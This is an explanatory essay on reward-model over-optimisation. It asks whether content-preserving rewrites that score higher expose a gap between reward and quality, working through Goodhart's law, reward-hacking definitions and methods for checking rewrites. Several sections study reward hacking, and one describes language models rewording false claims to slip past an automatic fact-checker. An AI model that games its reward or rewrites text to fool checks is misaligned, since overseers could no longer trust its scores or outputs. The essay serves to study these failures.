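# Do content-preserving rewrites that raise a reward model's score reveal a gap between reward and quality?

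## Reward models, over-optimisation and the question about rewrites

A reward model is a language model that takes a question and an answer and outputs one number, a score for the answer. Developers train it on people's judgements and then use its scores in place of further human judgements, because teaching an AI system to give better answers takes far more judgements than anyone could pay people to make. The score stands in for quality, which here means how good the answer is for the person who asked, regardless of its score.

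A reward model's score can differ from an answer's quality. One way to look for a gap is to score an answer before and after a content-preserving rewrite, which makes the same claims with the same degree of certainty and changes only the presentation: wording, order, format and tone. If the rewrite scores higher, the score may be wrong, or the new presentation may be better and the higher score correct.

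### From pairs of answers to a score

Raters in a study usually read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, rather than scoring each answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI collected such comparisons for summaries of Reddit posts, and published 64,832 of them. They built the reward model from a language model that could already summarise. They added an output that produces a single number, and adjusted the parameters so that the summary the rater had chosen tended to get the higher number.

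How much higher? The usual link between scores and choices is a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score *r*<sub>A</sub> and answer B has score *r*<sub>B</sub>, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters choose A 50% of the time. If A scores 0.8 more, e<sup>−0.8</sup> is about 0.449 and 1/1.449 is about 0.69, so the prediction is 69%. For a difference of 2, it is 88%.

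The penalty for each training pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's choice. With a gap of 0.8, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.17 if the rater chose the other one. If the scores are tied, the penalty is 0.69 whichever answer the rater chose. Training lowers the average penalty over all the pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of its predictions. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and Stiennon and colleagues chose one by shifting them so that human-written summaries averaged 0. A score of 1.2 means nothing without other scores to compare it with, but a difference of 0.8 between two answers to the same question predicts how often raters will prefer the higher-scoring one.

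Nothing in this procedure records why a rater chose A. If the better summaries in the training data also tend to be longer, a reward model that gives points for length will predict the raters rather well. Stiennon and colleagues found a trace of exactly this. They had raters make small improvements to existing summaries, then checked whether their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the improved version higher. It did for 82.8% of the edits, and a separate group of people preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time, which is close. For improvements that made the summary shorter, though, the reward model's figure dropped to 62.6%, against 76.4% for people. (The paper's appendix has 66.0% and 76.2%, with the same pattern.)

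### Two ways to push the score up

The simpler method is best-of-n selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, even best-of-4 significantly raised human preference for the answers of WebGPT, a system that answered questions using a web browser, and best-of-64 beat the version OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning. This may be partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

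Reinforcement learning changes the language model. It writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, over and over. Left alone, this process can carry the language model a long way from where it started, so Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drift:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

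Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *r* the reward model's score. The two π terms are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model would write that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the trained model has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a given answer, the logarithm is about 2.3, so 2.3β is subtracted from the answer's score. They use the penalty to stop the language model from collapsing into one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

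The average of that logarithm over the trained model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, in units called nats. Best-of-4 comes to 0.64 nats, best-of-64 to 3.2 and best-of-1,000 to 5.9. So going from 64 candidates to 1,000 takes almost sixteen times the computation and adds less than 3 nats.

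### How over-optimisation came to light

Researchers use the term "over-optimisation" for pushing a reward model's score past the point where quality rises with it. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers against an early version of their reward model, varying the drift penalty from strong to weak, and asked raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, raters' preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

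One post came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. Its most heavily optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and goes on to a string of question marks, swearing and a plea for help. Most of the published samples repeat that pattern, whatever the post is about. According to the paper, the summaries still convey the rough gist, but they are so badly written that a high score can't be taken to guarantee decent prose.

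ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, can also be over-optimised. When Stiennon and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries, quality peaked sooner than with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level.

Tracing such curves in detail takes a great many human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for its InstructGPT system. Its score was their gold reward, which is the score a study uses to stand in for quality, whether it comes from a stronger reward model or a panel of people. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for checking and trained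 smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the gold reward changed.

It rose, then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL, they found that two simple curves fitted the gold reward *R*:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

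(This β is a fitted number, unrelated to the drift penalty.) Roughly, α is how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and β is how fast the climb wears off. Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero, the average for the starting model's answers, at *d* = α/β. So going twice as far in *d* as the best stopping point, which is four times as far in KL, gives no higher gold reward on average than taking the starting model's first answer.

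The best-of-n form was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when the experiment was later extended to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This successful prediction matters because a curve with two free parameters can fit many datasets after the fact.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the gold reward kept rising for longer. More training comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did barely better than chance. A bigger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. Surprisingly, the drift penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given KL. It made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

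The paper's appendix gives an example of best-of-n selection with a tiny reward model (12 million parameters), using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Candidates (n) | Answer with the top score, in brief | Reward model's score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A pipe that won't stay full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
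| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer to the riddle, "a sponge", turns up within ten candidates, but more searching replaces it with "a tornado". Gao and colleagues point out that one question is much noisier than the average over many, so the zigzag in the last column is expected. In the bottom row, however, the gold reward is higher for "a pothole" than for "a sponge". The gold reward comes from another reward model, which has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the set-up measures the gap between a small reward model and the gold labels, but misses any gap between those labels and what people actually want.

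Researchers were still measuring the effect in 2026. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), for example, used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters.

### The same claims in two wordings

In all these experiments, optimisation could change anything about an answer. A tornado is a different claim from a sponge, so the reward model's mistake there is easy to see. The falling curves show that reward models give undeserved points, partly because picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers whose scores are too high by chance. The curves don't show how many of those points go to false or missing content and how many go to presentation.

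A small example brings the second possibility into view. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to eat honey that has gone solid. An AI system answers:

Yes, it's usually safe. Honey goes solid when some of its sugar crystallises, which doesn't mean it has gone off. Standing the jar in warm water will make it runny again.

The rewrite reads:

Solid honey is usually safe to eat. It hardens because some of the sugar has crystallised, which is not a sign of spoilage. Standing the jar in warm water reverses this.

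The rewrite makes the same claims as the original. Its short, flat sentences make it sound more assured, but it keeps the word "usually". Without that word, it would make a stronger claim and would no longer be content-preserving.

Suppose a reward model gives the original 1.2 and the rewrite 2.0, both invented scores. The reward gain, the rewrite's score minus the original's, is 0.8. In the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, correcting one word in a summary, so that a girl "liked" the poster rather than "loved" him, raised the score by 0.82. Scores from two reward models are not strictly comparable, but the gain from headings and a firmer tone in this example is about as large as the gain from correcting a fact in theirs.

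The extra 0.8 doesn't by itself show that the reward model is wrong, even though the person with the jar learns nothing new from the second version. The model scores answers by predicting which ones raters will prefer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gain of 0.8 means that it expects 69 out of 100 raters to choose the version with the headings. Nobody has yet asked raters to compare the two versions, so we don't know whether that prediction is right.

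## What a reward gain at constant content proves

There is a short argument that the reward model must be wrong about the honey answers, and it needs no raters at all:

1. The original and the rewrite say the same thing.
2. The quality of an answer depends only on what it says.
3. The reward model gives the two versions different scores.
4. Therefore at least one of the scores is wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but one of them is false: quality doesn't depend only on what an answer says. If it did, two versions with the same content would be equally good, and scores of 1.2 and 2.0 couldn't both be right. Anyone can read the scores, and checking that the versions say the same thing is laborious but possible.

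An answer's presentation affects its quality because the person who asked has to read it. If someone asks what to do about a burnt hand, an answer that opens with "hold it under cool running water" is better than one that makes the same claims but doesn't mention the water until the fourth paragraph. Likewise, the over-optimised summaries in the study by Stiennon and colleagues were terrible even though they kept the rough gist of each post.

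### A weaker premise that is enough

The argument can do without the false claim. It only needs this one: the new presentation improved quality by less than the score rose. To see what follows from it, write the reward as quality plus error, *R* = *Q* + *E*, where the error is whatever the score contains besides quality. Subtracting the original's values from the rewrite's gives

$$\Delta R = \Delta Q + \Delta E$$

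Suppose 55 out of 100 raters choose the honey rewrite over the original. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the raters' choices stand for quality, which is only roughly right, then quality rose by 0.2 while the score rose by 0.8, and the other 0.6 is error. The quality gain divided by the reward gain, both in the same units, is the backed share. Here it is 0.25. (Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, report one minus this share as a "capture index", and only for reward gains of at least 0.25, because the ratio is unstable below that.)

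A backed share of 1 means the score rose by exactly as much as it should have. At 0 the whole gain is error, and below 0 the rewrite is worse than the original text despite its higher score. The original argument rests on the untested assumption that the share is 0. The repaired argument works for any share below 1, but it requires measuring the quality gain, which checking the content cannot do.

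The subtraction also cancels any scoring error that both versions share, so the test can't detect it. If both honey answers contained the same false claim and the reward model overrated both by 3 points, the reward gain would be unchanged. We also can't tell from the test which of the two scores is wrong. The rewrite may have scored 0.6 points too high, or the original may have scored 0.6 too low, perhaps because the reward model penalizes a chatty tone. In both cases reward has failed to track quality, but in the second the rewrite has only escaped an unfair penalty.

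A reward model can make this kind of mistake even when it scores all the right things. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term "misweighting" for a reward that captures the same aims as the true one but gets their relative importance wrong. For example, clear wording deserves some points, but a reward model misweights it if it gives too many.

### "The rewrite is clearer and deserves its score"

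A rewriter told to improve a text may have improved it, so a reward gain at constant content may reflect better writing rather than a gap between reward and quality. Much of what an experimenter counts as presentation is what an editor would call good writing, and the raters whose choices trained the reward model presumably liked clear answers for a reason.

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) study revisions that change only how scientific papers are presented. They accept that clarity can fairly raise a score, but point out that the AI reviewers they tested credited the revised papers with stronger science as well as better writing.

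It is reasonable to reward a rewrite for being clearer, but that reward should appear as credit for clarity. If the credit goes to the science, which the rewrite didn't change, better writing doesn't fully explain the higher score.

The reply leaves the size of the problem open, though, because a higher score may combine deserved points for the writing with undeserved points for the science, in unknown proportions. Better writing can also justifiably raise a reader's opinion of the science, by revealing a real contribution that the reader missed in a muddled version. Telling that case from inflation requires a measure of what the research is worth, which was missing in the first place.

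The reply is also hard to apply to reward models, because they output only a score. An AI reviewer writes out its reasons, so an experimenter can see what it gave credit for.

An experimenter can compare how much different edits raise the score within one reward model. If a firmer tone adds 0.8 to an answer's score and correcting a factual mistake adds about the same, then a defender of the score has to say that the tone is worth as much to the reader as the correction. That might be true for some answers, but it's a much stronger claim than "clarity helps", and raters can test it.

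### Picking the highest score

So far we have considered only one rewrite. In practice, experimenters often generate several and keep the one with the highest score, which changes the expected backed share in a way that is easy to calculate.

We assume that *n* rewrites of one answer are independent draws, and that their quality and error are normally distributed and independent of each other. We also assume that the average error is zero, so reward and quality have the same mean, μ. The variance of the reward is then the variance of quality plus the variance of error.

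How much does a high score tell us about quality? When two quantities are jointly normal, the best guess of one given the other lies on a straight line, with a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. The covariance of *Q* with *Q* + *E* is just the variance of *Q*, because the error is independent. So

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid R = r] = \mu + \frac{\operatorname{var}(Q)}{\operatorname{var}(Q) + \operatorname{var}(E)}\,(r - \mu)$$

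The selection looks only at scores. Once we have the winner's score, the fact that it beat the others adds nothing to what we know about its quality, so the formula applies to the winner too. Averaging over the possible winning scores gives

$$\text{backed share} = \frac{\text{expected quality gain}}{\text{expected reward gain}} = \frac{\operatorname{var}(Q)}{\operatorname{var}(Q) + \operatorname{var}(E)}$$

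Both gains are measured from the average rewrite. Gao and colleagues give the same straight line for the gold reward, and describe it as optimisation effort being split between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. That split doesn't depend on *n*, so drawing more rewrites raises both gains by the same factor.

In an invented example, quality has a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary answers to a question, and error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Among rewrites of a single answer, those figures are 0.2 and 0.4, so the rewrites' scores have a standard deviation of √(0.04 + 0.16), or about 0.45. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 16 rewrites should beat the average rewrite by about 0.79.

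| | Ordinary answers | Rewrites of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of quality | 1 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of error | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Backed share | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Best of 16: reward gain | 1.97 | 0.79 |
| Best of 16: quality gain | 1.58 | 0.16 |
| Best of 16: gain in error | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Pairs in which the higher score goes to the better answer | 85% | 65% |

(The last row uses another standard result for normal variables: the chance is ½ + arcsin(√*s*)/π, where *s* is the backed share.)

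Holding the content fixed has removed most of the differences in quality but little of the reward model's error, so choosing the highest-scoring rewrite mainly selects for error. The winning rewrite's score overstates its quality by 0.63 points, compared with 0.39 for the winning ordinary answer, although errors among the rewrites are slightly smaller.

Both columns could describe the same reward model, which makes it hard to judge a model as a whole by a rewrite test. This model ranks a respectable 85% of ordinary pairs correctly, and four fifths of what it rewards among ordinary answers is real quality. Its backed share of 0.2 among rewrites therefore doesn't mean that four fifths of its reward is unfounded in general. Good accuracy on ordinary pairs is also no evidence that a model can judge between two wordings of the same content.

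The numbers also rest on the assumption that most of the error depends on presentation. If a reward model's errors came mainly from misjudging facts, all the rewrites of one answer would share them, and holding the content fixed would remove the error along with the quality differences. Whether the error stays at 0.4 or drops to 0.05 has to be measured for each reward model. At 0.05, the backed share among these rewrites would be 0.94.

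The formula compares the winner with the average rewrite, but a reward gain is measured against the original. If the rewriter improves nearly every text, the average rewrite is already better than the original, and that part of the gain does not come from selection.

### Extreme errors and errors that go with quality

In a normal distribution, extreme errors are very rare, and one of more than five standard deviations occurs less than once in a million draws. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error beyond a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as that size grows, so extreme errors are much more common.

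Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of the selected answers falls back to the average for all answers as the score needed for selection rises. Very high scores then nearly always come from a very large error on an answer of ordinary quality, and the backed share goes to zero. They also proved that if the error is independent of quality and has a tail thinner than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising with the score.

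Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that mostly looked close to normal, though one set of plots was ambiguous. These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and the tests didn't involve rewrites. An experimenter can check the normal model directly by measuring the backed share at different values of *n*. Under the normal model, the share is the same for the best of 4 as for the best of 64, so a steady drop as *n* grows is a sign that the normal model is wrong.

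Independence is also doubtful, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. Selecting on the score can fail to find the best answers even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, the errors meet this condition, but only answers within one standard deviation of average quality have any error. With strong enough selection, nearly all the winners are middling answers whose errors happened to raise their scores.

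Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case in which quality and error are both normal but have a covariance *c*. In the notation used here, the backed share becomes

$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(Q) + c}{\operatorname{var}(Q) + \operatorname{var}(E) + 2c}$$

They assume that quality varies more than error does. Under that assumption the top line is always positive, and a negative covariance actually helps. Among rewrites of one answer the assumption is likely to fail, and then the effect of the covariance changes direction. With the standard deviations from before:

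| Correlation between quality and error | Backed share, ordinary answers | Backed share, rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| +0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Among ordinary answers, a negative correlation between error and quality means good answers get slightly too few points and bad ones slightly too many. This narrows the gaps between scores but mostly preserves their order, so a one-point lead reflects more quality than it otherwise would. Among the rewrites, the errors are bigger than the differences in quality, so with a negative correlation the wordings with the most undeserved points tend to serve readers worst. Padding could produce this pattern if extra words raise the score and waste the reader's time. At a correlation of −0.75, the backed share is −0.25, and picking the highest-scoring of 16 rewrites raises the score by 0.50 while lowering quality by 0.12.

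With the same spread of quality and error, the highest-scoring rewrite could be worse than the average one, so 0.2 is not the worst case.

### Goodhart's law and test theory

Economists know a version of this problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms, all of which can occur in a rewrite test.

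The selection formula describes regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on a noisy score also selects on the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this variant is the easiest to beat, because you can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount a high score. That is right if you work out the discount for the pool of answers you are selecting from. If you learned from ordinary answers to multiply score differences by 0.8, you would predict a quality gain of 0.63 for the best of the 16 rewrites, but the expected gain is 0.16.

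In extremal Goodhart, optimizing for high scores produces answers unlike any on which the score was accurate. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to reward length and keeps doing so after extra length stops helping. They attribute the fall in gold reward in their experiments mainly to this mechanism, because regressional Goodhart alone would never lower the gold reward.

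Causal Goodhart involves an intervention, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who raises students' grades by changing them, without the students learning anything. A content-preserving rewrite can work in the same way. Suppose informative answers in the training data tended to have headings, so headings helped predict which answers raters would choose. Adding headings to the honey answer would give it a feature associated with informative answers without adding any information. Unlike changing the grades, though, the rewrite may also do some good by helping the reader.

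Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that deliberately exploits the measure for its own aims. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were not capable enough to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models became capable enough.

The interpretation of a reward gain depends on whether the experimenter selected among rewrites or specified a change. If a rewriter produces 16 versions without regard to the score and the experimenter keeps the top one, the selection formula gives a fair first guess at the share of the gain backed by quality. But if the experimenter told the rewriter to add headings, the gain measures the effect of headings on the score, and the formula doesn't estimate how much of that effect is deserved.

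*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. This distinction applies across all four mechanisms. For rewrites, the weak law roughly corresponds to a backed share of 0 and the strong law to a negative one.

People who design exams call the underlying fault "construct-irrelevant variance", a term the psychologist Samuel Messick used for differences in test scores that come from something other than what the test is supposed to measure (the "construct"). If a maths exam uses convoluted sentences, some of the differences in marks will reflect reading ability. Messick also discussed the opposite case, in which the test's format lets people do well for irrelevant reasons. A rewrite that gains undeserved points is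 closer to this second case.

The idea is useful here because it requires us to decide first what the score is supposed to measure. If the construct is factual accuracy alone, presentation is irrelevant, so any difference between the scores of two versions with the same claims is an error, and the simple argument at the start of this section works as it stands. If the construct is quality for the person who asked, presentation is partly relevant, and only the part of the gain beyond what the better presentation justifies counts against the reward model. Two people with different constructs in mind can therefore disagree about whether the same reward gain of 0.8 shows a fault.

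### Errors that exist and errors that optimisation exploits

Showing that a rewrite scores higher than it deserves doesn't prove that a language model trained on this reward will learn to write that way, or that its answers will get worse.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when two reward functions, such as a reward model's score and true quality, are "hackable". The definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing answers, possibly partly at random. A language model is a policy. The score and quality are hackable if, for some pair of policies, the score is higher on average for one and quality is higher on average for the other. Ties don't count, so a rewrite that raises the score and leaves quality unchanged is not by itself an example. Neither is a rewrite with a backed share of 0.25, because its score and quality both go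 up.

But such a rewrite can easily be turned into an example where the worse system scores higher. Suppose the two honey answers are equally good, and the useless reply "Honey is made by bees" scores −1. One system always gives the original answer and averages 1.2. Another gives the rewrite nine times out of ten and the useless reply the rest of the time, so it averages 0.9 × 2.0 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. The second system is plainly worse, but it scores higher because the undeserved 0.8 it gains from each rewrite outweighs what it loses by giving a useless reply one time in ten.

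Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if every randomised policy is allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. No real reward model ranks everything exactly as quality does, so by this standard practically all of them are hackable, whatever a rewrite test shows. With a finite list of policies, however, a score can be imperfect and still never reverse the true order.

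A condition that nearly every reward model meets can't be used to identify the ones that will cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead requires the score to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, which for a language model could be the model before optimisation. The score then counts as hackable only if optimising it fully leads to reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this condition as an inequality in which the policy that scores best has a lower true reward than the base policy. A model that learned to add a few over-rewarded headings would not meet the condition if the other things it learned improved its answers enough to make up for them.

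A rewrite test can't show whether a reward model is hackable in this looser sense, because the test covers only a few answers and the definition concerns the end point of optimisation. But a rough calculation can show whether optimisation is likely to reach a particular error. The calculation also requires knowing how often the language model writes in the over-rewarded style before optimisation, which the test doesn't measure.

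If the policy uses the style once in 1,000 answers, best-of-16 sampling will produce at least one answer in that style on about 1.6% of questions. Users will therefore hardly ever see the reward model's error, even though it exists.

Reinforcement learning can go much further, depending on the drift penalty β. The policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, where *r* is the answer's score, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the over-rewarded style adds 0.8 points to the score, its odds against the plain style are multiplied by *e*<sup>0.8/β</sup>. With β at 0.2, that factor is about 55, which raises the odds from 1:1,000 to roughly 1:18. Halving β to 0.1, with the same reward model, raises the factor to about 2,980 and the odds to about 3:1, making the over-rewarded style the more common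 one.

These figures describe the theoretical optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of it or never try the style. But they do mean that a reward gain of 0.8 is more worrying for a style the language model already uses occasionally than for one that would appear only in deliberate rewrites. An experimenter can check this by sampling a few thousand of the model's own answers and counting how many use the style.

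## Making the rewrites and checking that the content survived

We can attribute a reward gain to presentation only if the rewrite preserves the original's content. A language model told to polish an answer may accidentally change the content by correcting a mistake, dropping a qualification or adding a helpful detail. The score may then rise because the content improved, not because of the presentation.

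### What has to stay the same

Splitting the original and the rewrite into separate claims and comparing them one at a time is more reliable than judging whether the two have "the same meaning", which is too vague to check. A rewrite preserves content if every claim in each version has a match in the other, and the matching claims have the same certainty and scope. "Safe", "usually safe" and "possibly safe" differ in certainty, while advice for adults and advice for everyone differ in scope.

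The honey rewrite seemed fine on a first reading. Claim by claim, it looks like this:

| Original | Rewrite | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's usually safe" | "Solid honey is usually safe to eat" | Yes. The question supplies the missing words |
| "Honey goes solid when some of its sugar crystallises" | "It hardens because some of the sugar has crystallised" | Nearly. "Because" states a cause that "when" only suggests |
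| "which doesn't mean it has gone off" | "which is not a sign of spoilage" | No. The rewrite is stronger |
| "Standing the jar in warm water will make it runny again" | "Standing the jar in warm water reverses this" | Yes |

The third row shows a real fault in the rewrite. Crystals could be weak evidence that honey has gone off even if they don't *mean* that it has, but the rewrite rules this out. Changing the phrase to "which doesn't mean it has spoiled" would fix the problem and keep the flat sentences.

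Rewrites that aim for an assured tone often make this mistake, because the easiest way to sound more certain is to claim more. Tone may also change the content even when both versions state the same claims. To test this, an experimenter can show each version to a separate group of readers and ask how likely, according to the answer, a jar of solid honey is to be safe. If one group says 85% and the other 95%, the tone has changed the certainty readers take from the answer, and the rewrite fails the standard even though it kept the word "usually".

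A workable rule is to reject a rewrite if it differs from the original in a way that could matter to the person who asked. Rejecting every rewrite that changes "when" to "because" would leave few. We should choose the rule before looking at any scores.

### Four kinds of edit

The simplest method is to have a program use a fixed template to make the same change to every answer, such as starting a new line after each sentence. A person can check the template once and look at a few awkward cases instead of reading every result. But templates cover only a narrow range of changes, and the results can look odd.

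Rewrites are also easy to check when the original answers are few and simple. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, trained reward models to prefer agreement, and then tested the models on paraphrases of those answers. Ordinary reward models ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly. "Implicit" reward models, which compute a score from the probabilities that a language model gives to the words of an answer, ranked all the original pairs correctly but got about 98% of the paraphrased pairs wrong. Bad rewrites can't explain these errors, because nobody could confuse a paraphrased "yes" with a "no".

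Free paraphrase covers far more wordings. The rewriter, usually a language model, freely rewords the whole answer, and the result reads naturally. But many things change at once, so we can't tell which change raised the reward, and every paraphrase needs its own check.

A third option is to change one named attribute, such as length or the amount of jargon, which makes it easier to tell what caused a gain in score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this in both directions, adding a behaviour to the lower-scoring of two answers and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In its best result, 65% of the proposed behaviours raised the score when added, but only 48% also lowered it when removed. The rewriter was instructed to preserve unrelated content "as much as possible", which doesn't guarantee that it did. Some attributes can't be changed without changing the content,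 as the exercise answers below show.

Finally, a program can delete one behaviour and keep the rest verbatim, as Wang and colleagues did with formatting, closing summaries, disclaimers and several others. Deletion adds no new wording, which prevents most additions of content, but it can still remove content. Removing bullet points loses nothing, but a disclaimer such as "see a doctor if the burn blisters" is a claim, and possibly the most important one in the answer. Deleting a qualification also makes the claim it qualified stronger.

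Templates and formatting deletions are the safest choice for a first test, because a reader can verify them almost completely. Free paraphrase is closer to what a language model might do under optimisation, but a test that uses it depends much more on the checks that the content survived.

### A paraphrase check in practice

Razin and colleagues also tested their reward models on ordinary chat answers. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase 400 answers, in 200 pairs, and told it to keep the meaning and nuance but reuse as little of the wording as possible. They then read 40 randomly chosen paraphrases and judged 39 valid. GPT-5 mini checked all 400 and flagged 9 (2.25%) as possibly invalid.

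The one failure in the hand check came from a question with a single correct answer, such as the name of a country. Telling a model to avoid the original words works badly for such questions. According to the published prompts, GPT-4.1 was given only the answer to rewrite and GPT-5 mini only the two versions to compare, so neither had the question that made the exact name matter. A rewriter and a checker should both get the question.

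The ordinary reward models ranked 75.2% of the original pairs correctly and 68.7% of the paraphrased ones, a drop of about 13 pairs in 200. Nine bad paraphrases can affect at most nine pairs, so they can't explain the whole drop if GPT-5 mini found all the bad ones.

The hand check alone wouldn't support that conclusion. One failure in 40 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or about 50 bad paraphrases out of 400. The argument therefore depends on GPT-5 mini, which was asked whether the two texts had "similar meaning". The honey rewrite, with its stronger claim about spoilage, would probably pass that test.

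### When the claim changes and the rewrite still counts

Work in a related field shows how badly a study can go wrong at this step. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models reword 400 false claims, each with evidence against it, to get them past an automatic fact-checker. Such a rewrite usually counts as a success if the fact-checker no longer rejects the claim.

One of the false claims was "Danger UXB is a desk", when it is a British television series. A rewrite changed this to "Danger UXB is a television series", and the fact-checker correctly stopped rejecting it. The usual count includes this as a success for the rewriter.

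Cen and colleagues split each claim into a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth, such as dates, quantities and negations. They counted a success only if the original false claim could still be recovered from the rewrite. The difference was largest for rewrites that weakened or left out a detail. These are the results against one of the two fact-checkers, which had correctly rejected 375 of the original claims:

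| Rewriter | Successes by the usual count | Left after a similarity filter | Left after the claim check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 154 | 151 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 294 | 120 | 1 |

In the worst case, the success rate for Mistral-7B, a small open model, fell from 78.4% to 0.27%. With a different style of rewrite and the other fact-checker, 171 of GPT-4.1's 189 successes kept the false claim.

The same thing can happen with a reward model. If a rewrite corrects a mistake in the answer, the score should rise, and an experimenter who misses the correction will wrongly record the rise as a flaw in the reward model.

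Cen and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to restore the original claim in 40 successful rewrites that had changed it, making as few edits as possible. All 40 then passed the claim check, but only 9 still got past the fact-checker. The sample is small, but the method carries over well to reward models. One can restore the lost "usually", score the answer again, and see how much of the gain remains.

Their standard is too lenient for a reward test in one respect. It only requires a rewrite to keep the original claim, so the rewrite may also add things. For example, "Danger UXB is a desk that was once used in a British government office" passes. In an answer to a real question, an extra detail could raise the score by being useful, so a reward test has to reject additions as well as omissions.

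### What automatic checks miss

The check that takes the least compute is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with related meanings. A formula then scores how similar two lists are, up to a maximum of 1. The similarity filter in the table used this check with a threshold of 0.65 and removed only 3 of GPT-4.1's 154 successes.

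Raising the similarity threshold wouldn't necessarily help. Among GPT-4.1's successes against the second fact-checker, the rewrites that dropped details had an average similarity of 0.84, but only 5 of 83 kept the claim. Another style kept the claim in 171 of 189 cases and averaged 0.80. Less faithful rewrites can score higher because dropping one important word barely changes a sentence, while a faithful rewording can change most of it.

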